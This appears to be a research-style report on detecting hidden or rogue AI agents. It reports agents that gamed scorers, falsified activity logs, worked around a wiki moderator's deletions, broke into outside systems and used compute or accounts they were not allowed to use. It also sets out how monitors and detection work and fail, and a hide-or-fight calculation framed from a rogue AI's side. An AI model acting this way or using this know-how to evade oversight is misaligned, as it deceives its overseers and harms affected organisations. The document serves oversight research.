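| Odd patterns in purchasing, budgets and official filings | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code, including accidental leaks | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Weak security at software suppliers | Medium | Medium |
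| Habits in how agents set up websites and servers | Medium | Medium |
| Decisions that a human attacker would be unlikely to make | Medium | Medium |
| Activity that is non-stop or too fast for a human | Medium | Low |

Traffic to AI companies is valuable for detecting hidden agents because an agent can't easily do without it. According to a cybersecurity director whom the team interviewed, the most advanced models need at least 8 to 16 processors, and only a few companies run them at scale, so an agent that uses one usually has to go through those companies. The director called watching this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". However, the strategy gets only a medium rating for feasibility because legitimate programmers' traffic would cause so many false alarms.

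An AI with its own hardware wouldn't produce this traffic. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that the only outside sign of such an AI might be a report from somebody who had dealt with it. One interviewee expected such systems to become rarer, because rising memory prices were pushing AI towards the big providers. But Palisade's tests of Qwen3.6-27B had already shown that a single processor could be enough for a model that copies itself.

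Timing is at the bottom of the table because agents can easily imitate human timing. Agents don't sleep, and one was active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break. But experts expected future agents to limit their activity to office hours, and one pointed out that attackers and defenders had been competing over timing for years. Another thought an agent with no deadline might look human without trying to, because it did a large job in ordinary steps. The study gives timing a feasibility rating of "medium" in its summary but "low" in its chapter on behaviour.

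The two traces with the best ratings are less useful against a hidden AI than their ratings suggest. All three experts interviewed about behaviour considered excessive thoroughness a good sign of an AI. Human intruders get tired and do the minimum, whereas an AI might use the skills of a government spy agency on a trivial target. This seems a fair description of many agents in 2026. But an AI trying to stay hidden would have a good reason to do less, and people would have to find its work before they could notice that it was excessive.

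The conversations come from *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a project at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The researchers searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI and scheming and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. Among more than 183,420 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026, they found 698 incidents related to scheming, or about 1 for every 260 transcripts, and none were catastrophic. The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold, so more discussion probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

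This method finds only misbehaviour that a user has noticed and posted about, and a secret copy on a rented server has no user. The "high" rating therefore makes sense for assistants with concealed aims, but much less sense for hidden copies. AI incident databases have the same weakness and are slower. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that a report can take days, weeks or months to appear in one.

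The interviewees also disagreed about anomaly detection, in which software learns what normal activity looks like and flags everything else. An AI safety researcher considered it the best way to find a kind of threat that nobody has seen before. An AI security engineer who had spent years trying it on servers and browsers said "we never really succeeded at that". It had worked better for people to write descriptions of known threats and have software look for matches. That is difficult to do for hidden AI while nobody has an example to describe. One interviewee said that security teams don't record whether an attack involved AI, because it makes no difference to stopping it, so they aren't gathering examples either.

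Bollinger and colleagues say they have not validated any of this on real incidents, because there were no confirmed ones when they wrote. Within weeks, that had partly changed. In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* discussed several incidents in which advanced models had acted against real systems without authorisation, and placed them at level 2 on the institute's scale of 0 to 5. Researchers could now check which of the 12 traces those models left. But the models were not running secretly on machines of their own, so the incidents can't show how well the traces would reveal an AI that was hiding that way.

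### How long computer intruders stay hidden

Computer break-ins are probably the closest comparison with plenty of data. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the cases the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders went undiscovered for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for spies and for North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false identities. Intruders who used a program called BRICKSTORM stayed hidden for nearly 400 days.

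IBM's yearly study of data breaches, which covered 602 organisations in 2026, gives much longer times. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), companies took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) notes that the total, 247 days, rose for the first time after five years of improvement. IBM's figure is higher partly because it is a mean, which a few very long breaches can pull up, while Mandiant's is a median.

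The Mandiant figures can be turned into monthly risks for the toy model of hiding or fighting, if intruders face the same risk of discovery every month:

| Intruders | Time to discovery | Monthly risk of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 14 days | 78% |
| Spies and North Korean IT workers | 122 days | 16% |
| Users of BRICKSTORM | nearly 400 days | 5% |

In the two-year example, hiding was the better choice for the AI if its monthly risk of being found was below about 9.1%. An AI that hid only as well as a typical spy would do better to fight at once, while one that hid as well as the users of BRICKSTORM would do better to wait. The real risks are probably lower than those in the table, because Mandiant can't count intruders nobody has found.

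BRICKSTORM lasts so long because it sits on network equipment that ordinary security software doesn't monitor. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the overall median largely to intruders who use such blind spots. Meanwhile, organisations were the first to notice their intruders in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. This fits the example of the 1,000 copies, because defenders can get better at finding the intruders they can see while the others stay longer.

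Discovery may also come too late to be much use. Many organisations delete their activity records after 90 days. If they find an intruder after 400 days, they can't tell how it got in or what it did for most of that time. Investigators who found one copy of a hidden AI would need those records to trace the others.

Kutscher advises security teams to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent, because a minor infection now often leads to a serious attack within seconds. This is sensible for a company worried about ransomware, but it would make a team looking for something as rare as a hidden AI chase even more false alarms.

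A hidden AI would differ from human intruders in several ways, most of which would make it harder to find. Criminals who want a ransom have to announce themselves eventually, which shortens the median time before intrusions are discovered, whereas a hidden AI might never need to. Human attackers often buy stolen passwords or share servers with other criminals, which gives investigators a way to trace them, but an AI might do everything itself. Defenders can often recognise a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) because every machine has the same program on it. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees expected a spreading agent to look like a swarm of bots on the network, but another warned that agents increasingly write new software for each place they run, which leaves no common pattern to search for.

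Investigators would also know much less about what the AI wanted. When they find a new group of Russian-backed hackers, they can draw on decades of knowledge about Russia. One interviewee called a rogue AI "a decontextualised threat" and compared it to an alien invasion. Bollinger and colleagues point out that this comparison goes too far for an AI that an institution installed on purpose, since people know what job it was given and who was supposed to supervise it.

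The size of large AI models helps defenders. The BRICKSTORM malware fits in the memory of a network device, but a model with a trillion parameters needs two large servers. An agent that uses a model hosted by an AI company could easily fit its text files on the device, but its traffic to the company might expose it.

### Why hiding may still be difficult

Searchers can find a hidden AI if just one method of detection works in any month. Suppose each of the 12 traces gives them a 1% chance of finding the AI each month. If the chances are independent, the combined monthly risk is 11.4%, which is above the 9.1% limit. Twelve very poor methods could therefore make a two-year wait a bad choice for the AI.

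To have a 94% chance of finding the AI within two years, searchers would have to act on every weak sign, and most of those signs would be false alarms. If they investigated only when two different traces pointed to the same system in the same month, they would avoid most false alarms, but their chance of finding the AI would drop to 14%. If they kept their records and could connect any two signs from the whole two years, it would be 78%. That is still too low, because detection has to exceed 90% before hiding becomes the AI's worse choice, but searchers could gain a lot by keeping records for longer and comparing them.

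The calculation treats the traces as independent, which makes the search look more effective than it would be. An AI running on its own hardware would avoid several of the traces at once.

How precise a search can be depends partly on who is allowed to see the evidence. Bollinger and colleagues rate the chance of spotting unexpected copies as low for outsiders but high for anyone with regulatory access to cloud companies' records. An interviewee considered it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share such data voluntarily, which is one reason the team proposes an international monitoring body.

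Defenders can also set traps. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that appear to hold passwords and keys, and that require visitors to write some text before getting access. Different models write this text in recognisably different ways, which the researchers call a model's "accent". The researchers could tell which of 15 models was behind an attack about 90% of the time by combining the accent with what the agents said about themselves. When they told six models to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped to identify the models.

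This is encouraging for attribution, but thousands of people may be running the same model, so identifying the model doesn't reveal whose copy it is. A decoy catches only an AI that tries to break into it, and one running unnoticed on rented servers may never try. Agents may also learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an agent identified 97% of common decoys when it knew what to look for, compared with 19% when it didn't.

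Hiders make mistakes as well. In one real campaign that Pasquini and colleagues describe, investigators identified both the model and the software around it from files the attacker had accidentally left exposed. An AI may find it much harder to avoid mistakes for two years, on every machine it uses, than for a week.

AI could help most with the false alarms. If an AI could check an alarm for $1, checking all 10,090 in the first example would cost about $10,000, and investigators could afford to follow up much weaker signs. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that half of the organisations in its study already used AI agents to hunt for threats and respond to them, and that AI and automation were associated with savings of $1.93 million per breach. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that AI might favour defenders in the long run, because some traces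 in complicated systems may be impossible to remove completely.

Nobody has tested that idea, and the rise in IBM's average time to identify and contain a breach is a reason for some caution. AI can check alarms and records far faster than people can, but it can't check records that nobody kept. In the example of the 1,000 copies, the 50 that the method couldn't detect would never have raised an alarm for the AI to check.

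## What the AI activity discovered on public websites in 2026 shows

In early summer 2026, AI agents left about 17,000 posts on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The site's moderator noticed them within nine days and began deleting them as spam. Almost three months later, outside researchers worked out that AI agents had been writing to one another there, and OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own.

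OpenAI had started these agents and given them a task, so they were not a rogue deployment. But they were not supposed to post on websites, and the person trying to stop them didn't know what they were. The incident is therefore a real case of hidden AI activity, with dates and records that people can check.

### The messages on DseWiki

The researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published their findings on 4 September. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents first managed to write on it on 24 May. Their task was to answer timed research questions using the web, and they used the wiki to exchange answers, sources and ways around their restrictions.

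Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the researchers' timeline. The moderator noticed the posts on 2 June. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the following week. On 19 June, they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and started making backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last flurry on 1 and 2 July. Business Today (2026) reports that for several days the agents added pages about four times as fast as the moderator could remove them. The clean-up took tens of hours and continued for weeks after the agents had gone.

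Published counts of the posts differ mainly because they cover different things. The Reuters article that broke the story, Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reports more than 15,000 edits. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* puts the researchers' count at roughly 17,000 on DseWiki and 18,000 across all the sites they examined.

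The agents used more than 3,700 names, and about half of these suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The names are weak evidence, because anyone can sign a wiki post that way. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other companies. The researchers also found traffic from the service that fetches web pages for ChatGPT, and visits from OpenAI's own network. Together, these findings were strong evidence of a link to OpenAI even before the company acknowledged the incident on 5 September.

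The moderator could see the names from the start. But someone cleaning up a wiki has to delete the pages no matter who wrote them, and has little reason to investigate further. The technician in the earlier example was in much the same position, and closed the hidden AI's account without realising what it was.

### What OpenAI knew in June

OpenAI probably knew something about the wiki in June, although the public evidence is indirect. On 21 June, somebody on OpenAI's network in San Francisco visited DseWiki and browsed it as a person would. The editing stopped the next day. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that OpenAI had found out and that activity then plummeted, "likely due to OpenAI intervention". The editing would also have stopped if a training run had happened to end that day, but that would be quite a coincidence. The flurry of activity in July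 suggests that any intervention by OpenAI didn't stop everything.

Two people familiar with the matter gave Seetharaman and Satter a later date. They said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which on 4 September could have meant July or August. Both accounts could be true, because an engineer could have stopped some misbehaving agents in June without senior people hearing about it.

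OpenAI's public statement did not say what the company had known or when, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. In a letter of 9 September, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) noted the researchers' suggestion that OpenAI knew by June, and asked when the company had learned that its agents might have used other sites.

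OpenAI said it had not announced the incident because it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and reported it in research publications. It said it had handled the July attack on Hugging Face differently, as a security incident. Treating misalignment as a research question would also explain how staff could notice the posts without raising a wider alarm.

In late August, somebody outside OpenAI identified the posts as the work of AI agents. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that nobody noticed until then, but the moderator had already noticed, and OpenAI probably had too.

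### Whether the agents were hiding

News reports described the wiki as secret and hijacked, and some of the posts support that description. Agents discussed how to mask their behaviour, impersonate the site's moderators and use Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They also tried to keep their messages available after a moderator began deleting them.

But the agents wrote on public pages, in readable language, and often under OpenAI's name. The agent that warned the others about the deletions posted its warning on the wiki, where the moderator could read it. An AI trying to stay unnoticed would probably have posted less once somebody started removing its messages, but these agents made thousands more edits.

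Some of the discussion about concealment also seems to have led to very little. Edits sent through Tor would normally appear to come from outside Azure, and only 1.5% of the 17,000 edits did, so Tor can account for at most about 250 of them. The agents' supposed group identity was less prominent than the headlines suggest. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* mentions only three posts in which agents called themselves a "swarm".

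The simplest explanation for the backup pages is that the agents had limited time and were trying not to lose their answers. The researchers couldn't check this because they could read the posts but not the agents' private reasoning. Whatever the motive, the agents noticed a pattern in the moderator's actions and worked around it without being told to. An AI would need that ability to survive a long search. Many of the models in the Shanghai shutdown test lacked it and kept adding copies that an automated process removed.

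The agents may have chosen DseWiki because they could leave messages there, rather than because it was obscure. Old wikis were among the few places where they could do this, and such wikis tend to have few visitors. Willison suggests that the agents might have learned about the site during training, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how they found it.

### The search for other sites

The researchers found DseWiki by looking for this kind of activity. After the attack on Hugging Face, they wondered whether other AI agents had left traces on the internet, so they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, which kinds of websites AI agents might be able to write on. They then searched for examples.

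According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, once the findings were public, German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Within hours he was sharing sites that the report hadn't mentioned. He belongs to a volunteer group called Swarmchasers, which has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites.

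*OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, a second Reuters article by Satter and Seetharaman, compares the work of six investigators or groups. Many of them looked for strings of data that also appeared on DseWiki, for similar usernames, or for work on the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Their counts of previously unreported sites differed, and the highest was 23. Reuters couldn't verify every site, but everyone it spoke to agreed that there were more than ten.

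Most of the finds were small. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that a high school teacher's chemistry wiki received close to 30 edits between May and July. On some simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about the Iowa question. Axios notes that much of the volunteers' work hasn't been independently confirmed, and that the volunteers haven't traced most of the new sites to any company. An identical string of data is fairly good evidence that two sets of posts are connected, while a similar username is weaker evidence. Neither shows who was running the agents.

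Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there." Ecologists can sometimes estimate what two incomplete counts both missed by checking how much the counts overlap. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit group CivAI, counted 18 sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 12 sites were on both lists. Von Arx's group would then have found two-thirds of Yoon's sites. If it had also found two-thirds of all the sites, there would be about 35. The true number would probably be higher, because both searches started from the same wiki and were likely to find the same sites. But it could be lower if some of the finds were mistakes.

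The search worked well partly because wikis keep a history of their edits, which let the researchers rebuild pages that the moderator had deleted months before. It would not have found agents that wrote in a different style or used a private server.

### Activity on Wikimedia's sites

On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported similar activity in an investigation by Selena Deckelmann, its head of product and technology. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) summarises the investigation. Agents that the foundation attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, mostly in test areas that ordinary readers never see. The foundation considered a few edits to a citation tool's settings potentially malicious. Some agents also tried and failed to break into a public note-taking service, while others used it to write notes about their tasks.

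The foundation found no sign that the agents had compromised its systems or coordinated through them. Most of the burden came from their traffic, which included millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to one database service. This traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of that service on 13 May. OpenAI said it was analysing the activity with the foundation, but it had not confirmed that the agents were its own or been able to verify that its bots contributed to the outage.

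Nobody identified this activity sooner probably because so much other automated traffic surrounded it, which is an example of the false-alarm problem. In 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that bots were responsible for 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. Obscurity can't explain the delay, because Wikimedia's sites are among the busiest in the world and the foundation has a security team.

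### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face began with messages on one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but one reached the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who led the security response in July didn't know about the messages or realise what they meant.

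OpenAI had further chances to stop the agents. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) writes in a letter to OpenAI that the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that it let the tests continue both times. When the agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July, staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July. As on DseWiki, people removed the messages without understanding what was producing them, and the messages came back.

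Two days later, an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and by 11 July agents were running their own code on the company's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced on 16 July that an AI agent was responsible, although it didn't know whose. On 19 July, OpenAI, which owned the agents, received a security alert about unusual activity on its own systems, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. The outsiders who studied DseWiki, by contrast, had to infer the owner from names and addresses.

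The agents were mostly trying to pass a test that they couldn't pass honestly. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the answers they needed, but they believed that the scoring software would check how they had obtained them. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to find a way around that check. OpenAI's version of the software didn't include the check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

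This mistaken belief also explains much of the concealment in the case. Casar's letter says that agents tried to alter records of their activity to avoid detection. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by METR and Redwood Research, found that at least 20% of the agents examined showed clear interest in tampering with their records, and that about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. Whenever agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, never humans.

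Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and focused on a single week, so the agents might have had other motives at other times. Even if the agents only ever meant to deceive software, the falsified records would matter because they can also mislead a person who reads them later.

### Anthropic's four intrusions

Anthropic disclosed four comparable incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

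Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which do not include a separate one that UK government testers reported. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model that believes it is in a simulation has little reason to hide. The finding is therefore little evidence of how a model would behave if it knew its surroundings were real.

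The dates in the OpenAI and Wikimedia cases make it possible to compare how quickly different people noticed the activity:

| Activity | Who noticed | Time since it began | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on DseWiki | The site's moderator | 9 days | Pages of apparent spam |
| | OpenAI (probably) | 4 weeks | Unknown; visits from its network suggest that it knew |
| | Outside researchers | About 3 months | Names, edit history and internet addresses |
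| Posts on other websites | Volunteers | Up to 4 months | Names, phrases and questions that matched DseWiki |
| Activity on Wikimedia's sites | Wikimedia Foundation | Reported nearly 5 months after the May outage | Edits, notes and heavy traffic |
| OpenAI's internal message board | An OpenAI team | About 2 weeks | Messages and forbidden internet access |
| | OpenAI's security staff | 68 days | An alert about unusual use of credentials |
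| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | At most 6 days | Activity on its own servers |
| | OpenAI | 10 days | Its investigation of the alert |

In several of these cases, somebody noticed the activity within about two weeks, which is similar to Mandiant's median detection time for ordinary intruders. It often took months to work out what the activity was or who was behind it. The agents sent thousands of messages and made little effort to avoid notice, so a careful AI would probably go undetected for longer.

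### Whether a copy could have left

After the attack on Hugging Face, some people argued that OpenAI should have to show that none of its models had left a copy of itself running elsewhere. Others replied that nothing suggested this had happened. The first group answered that OpenAI had missed the attack for days and might also have missed a copy.

There are good technical reasons to think that no model weights left OpenAI's servers. Companies generally keep a model's weights on separate servers from those where agents run code, and they limit how much data can leave the servers holding the weights. OpenAI's agents did gain full control of one of its research clusters, but OpenAI says that cluster supported the virtual computers in which agents work. If OpenAI has complete traffic records from the servers that held the weights, it could check those records for a transfer large enough to contain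 a model.

A check like that would not rule out a smaller escape. Like an OpenClaw agent, an escaped agent could take only its text files, then use stolen login details to keep running on a model that never left the data centre. Data did leave the data centre. In an update to its first announcement of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had used one outside account to relay traffic and another to store data. It also said that it had shut down and encrypted the internal model most responsible for the attack, so an escaped agent could no longer run on it. But agents using GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part, and that model was already in public use.

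To rule out this kind of escape, investigators would have to account for every outside login the agents obtained and everything they stored. Casar asked OpenAI what had happened to those credentials and data, and on what basis it could say that it had found every unauthorised action. Finding nothing is more reassuring when the search was thorough, and outsiders later found agent activity on more than ten websites that OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI may already have known about those sites, but if it didn't, its search could also have missed a few text files on somebody else's server.

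## Detecting unauthorised AI agents inside AI companies

An AI that stayed on its developer's servers wouldn't need to move its weights, rent a machine or pay for electricity, because the processors are already there and agents have permission to use many of them. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy group's account of research by METR, reports that agents inside leading AI companies often have permissions comparable to a human employee's. An agent that can start a job for an employee can probably also start an unauthorised one, and METR knew of no company with strict requirements for people to oversee what the agents do.

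An unauthorised AI agent's job would be hard to pick out inside an AI company because so much legitimate work looks the same. Google told METR that its staff use AI in "almost all work that involves writing code", and Anthropic said that AI writes a large percentage of its code. A program that ran a language model all night would seem odd at most companies, but many of an AI company's machines are there to do exactly that.

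A small rogue deployment would also use very little of the company's hardware. The two servers that could run 56 agents in the earlier calculation have 16 processors between them. If the company had 100,000 processors (an invented figure), that would be 0.016% of them, too little to notice in the total.

### What a company can see and stop

But a company can also record which job is using each processor, who started it and what it has done since, so it doesn't have to rely on the total. If 10,000 jobs were running and it took five minutes to confirm that a person wanted each one, checking them all would take about 830 hours, or two working days for a team of 50. Nobody could check all the rented servers in the world this way.

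The company can also switch everything off. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every job that runs a model in the company's research infrastructure. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. People may take much longer to decide. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an OpenAI case in which monitoring software flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

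Checking that every job on a list has an owner would miss an agent doing unauthorised work inside an authorised job. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test that OpenAI had set them, so if someone had asked who owned that job, an employee would truthfully have claimed it.

### METR's study of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report examined whether agents could start a rogue deployment inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering). The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored agents. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, agreed with the company on what could be made public, and published a joint report in May.

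METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Means covers what the agents were able to do, motive covers whether they might try something harmful, and opportunity covers whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards. METR studied whole companies because opportunity depends on those safeguards, so the same model could be quite safe at one company and dangerous at another.

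METR's tests found that agents' abilities were very uneven. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as they could easily check their progress. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode about the study, describes a test in which Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at distinguishing 16 effective strategies for subverting the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones.

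The test is small, with only 32 strategies. Guessing would get 16 right on average, and a model that judged correctly 60% of the time would average about 19, so luck could easily hide the difference. But even a 60% success rate would be poor for an agent that had to get many such choices right in a row to stay hidden.

The evidence on motive came mostly from cheating. METR collected 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their instructions, deceived people, or both. It took them from developers' publications, private company reports and its own tests. Secure AI Now reports that 16% of the successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. On one programming task that METR had made especially hard, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, an agent accidentally saw the correct answer, then made its own less precise so that it wouldn't look suspiciously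 good.

80,000 Hours suggests that an agent that cheats on tests might also start a rogue deployment to get more compute. Agents usually have a limited compute budget, and one that is about to run out could finish its task by taking more. Opus 4.6 did something similar on a very small scale. It was told to use a particular older model, but the account it had been given was out of credit, so it searched online and used somebody's free model instead.

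This is a much weaker motive than the one in the argument for hiding. METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that takes compute to finish a task has no use for it afterwards. Secure AI Now argues that the difference between cheating on a task and subverting oversight to stay independent is a difference in capability. That seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because the aims also differ, and a more capable agent that cheats might still stop when the task was done. But the distinction may matter less as tasks get longer, because an agent with a six-month project could have a reason to keep its extra compute secret for that long.

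METR found that the companies' monitors caught many real instances of bad behaviour but varied in quality. These monitors are usually AI models that read an agent's actions, and often its chain of thought, and alert a person if something looks wrong. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model, and he disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Anthropic has been fixing the weaknesses as people find them.

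But Rein could plan in private, which was a large advantage over a real model. METR writes that monitors with access to Rein's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plot almost immediately. A model has to do most of its difficult planning in its chain of thought, where a monitor can read it. METR concluded that none of the companies' best models could do long sequences of reasoning without writing them down.

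That protection may not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), written for AISI, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

Companies also generally use their own models to watch their own models, so a monitor might share a misaligned agent's aims, just as an AI searching for a hidden AI might. 80,000 Hours describes a partial remedy, in which the company shows the monitor invented examples of misconduct and checks that it flags them. In May 2026, companies weren't yet doing this on a large scale, because most didn't think collusion was a problem. The remedy would fail if the monitor could tell invented examples from real ones.

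### Routine monitoring and active investigation

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. A small deployment is one that uses roughly as much compute as the agent's human user could get and is hidden from that user's casual checks. METR also judged that agents couldn't hide a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

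These judgements are compatible because routine monitoring and investigation are different obstacles. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) treats monitoring a system during operation and investigating an incident afterwards as separate parts of oversight, each of which could get harder in its own way. Routine monitoring runs constantly and has to let nearly every action through so that work can continue. An agent can pass it by making each action look ordinary.

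Investigators already suspect something, and they can spend days on a single job. They can compare the agent's transcript with the commands it ran, the login details it used and the company's cloud bills. To stay hidden, an agent would need all those records to be consistent, including records of things it did before it knew that anyone would look, because a single inconsistency could expose the whole deployment.

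An agent that lasts long enough will also give routine monitoring many chances to catch it. If monitors had only a 5% chance of catching each unauthorised action, independently of the others, they would have a 92% chance of catching an agent that took 50 such actions. Similarly, Rein estimated that Anthropic's monitoring might well miss a particular act by a misaligned model, but that a model that tried to achieve anything substantial would probably be caught within days, or at most weeks.

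If half of such models were caught within two weeks, the monthly risk of detection would be 78%, the same as for Mandiant's typical intruder. That is far above the toy model's limit for even a six-month wait. By this estimate, a rogue deployment at Anthropic would have been a bad place for an AI in early 2026 to wait for a better chance. The AI might still have used the few days before it was caught to make later sabotage easier, although 80,000 Hours expects staff would have found and reversed most of this work afterwards.

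OpenAI took more than two months to look properly into its agents' forbidden messages, but then needed only a day to connect the agents to the Hugging Face attack. This supports METR's view that agents would not survive an investigation. It also suggests that a company might take a long time to start one.

OpenAI has since made it easier to stop an agent on suspicion alone. Under the rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes immediately to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company also extended its monitoring, which had previously left out some training and other runs in which models used tools.

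OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the activity it covers, not counting the work lost when a false alarm pauses a legitimate run. A company racing its competitors will be tempted to use less compute for monitoring and to pause fewer runs.

Investigators also need records that agents can't tamper with. Rein writes that current AIs still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that the incidents of 2026 left a great deal of evidence in chains of thought and logs. But some agents in the Hugging Face case tampered with such records. Rein therefore wants companies to protect the systems that record and display agents' activity as carefully as any other critical part of their security.

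### How far to trust the findings

METR had more freedom in this study than in its earlier work for AI companies, which sometimes required it to submit reports for approval. The four companies had no right to approve the joint report. But each could leave the study at any point before approving the release of its private information, and METR would not have told the public. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, and a company with embarrassing results would have had the most reason to do so.

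The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it seemed highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective call. METR depends on good relations with the companies and says this affected which redactions it contested. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. Outsiders therefore can't fully check METR's conclusions, though this doesn't make them wrong.

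The most detailed evidence about monitoring also came from one company, Anthropic. It was the only one of the four to let a METR researcher attack its monitors from inside, after a member of its staff proposed the exercise. The other companies' monitors could be better or worse than Anthropic's.

Ajeya Cotra, who led the study with Hjalmar Wijk, has since argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that much more of the evidence should be published, because AI companies' claims about safety are too vague for anyone to verify. If evaluators published their findings and methods, outside scientists could form their own views and judge how good the evaluators were. This argument is persuasive for most kinds of evidence, but it is harder to apply to a monitor's weaknesses, because a detailed account of them could help the next agent that reads it evade the monitor.

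### METR's forecast

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months" and tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026. By early December, it had not published a second report on the four companies. It had done detailed work at Anthropic, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report.

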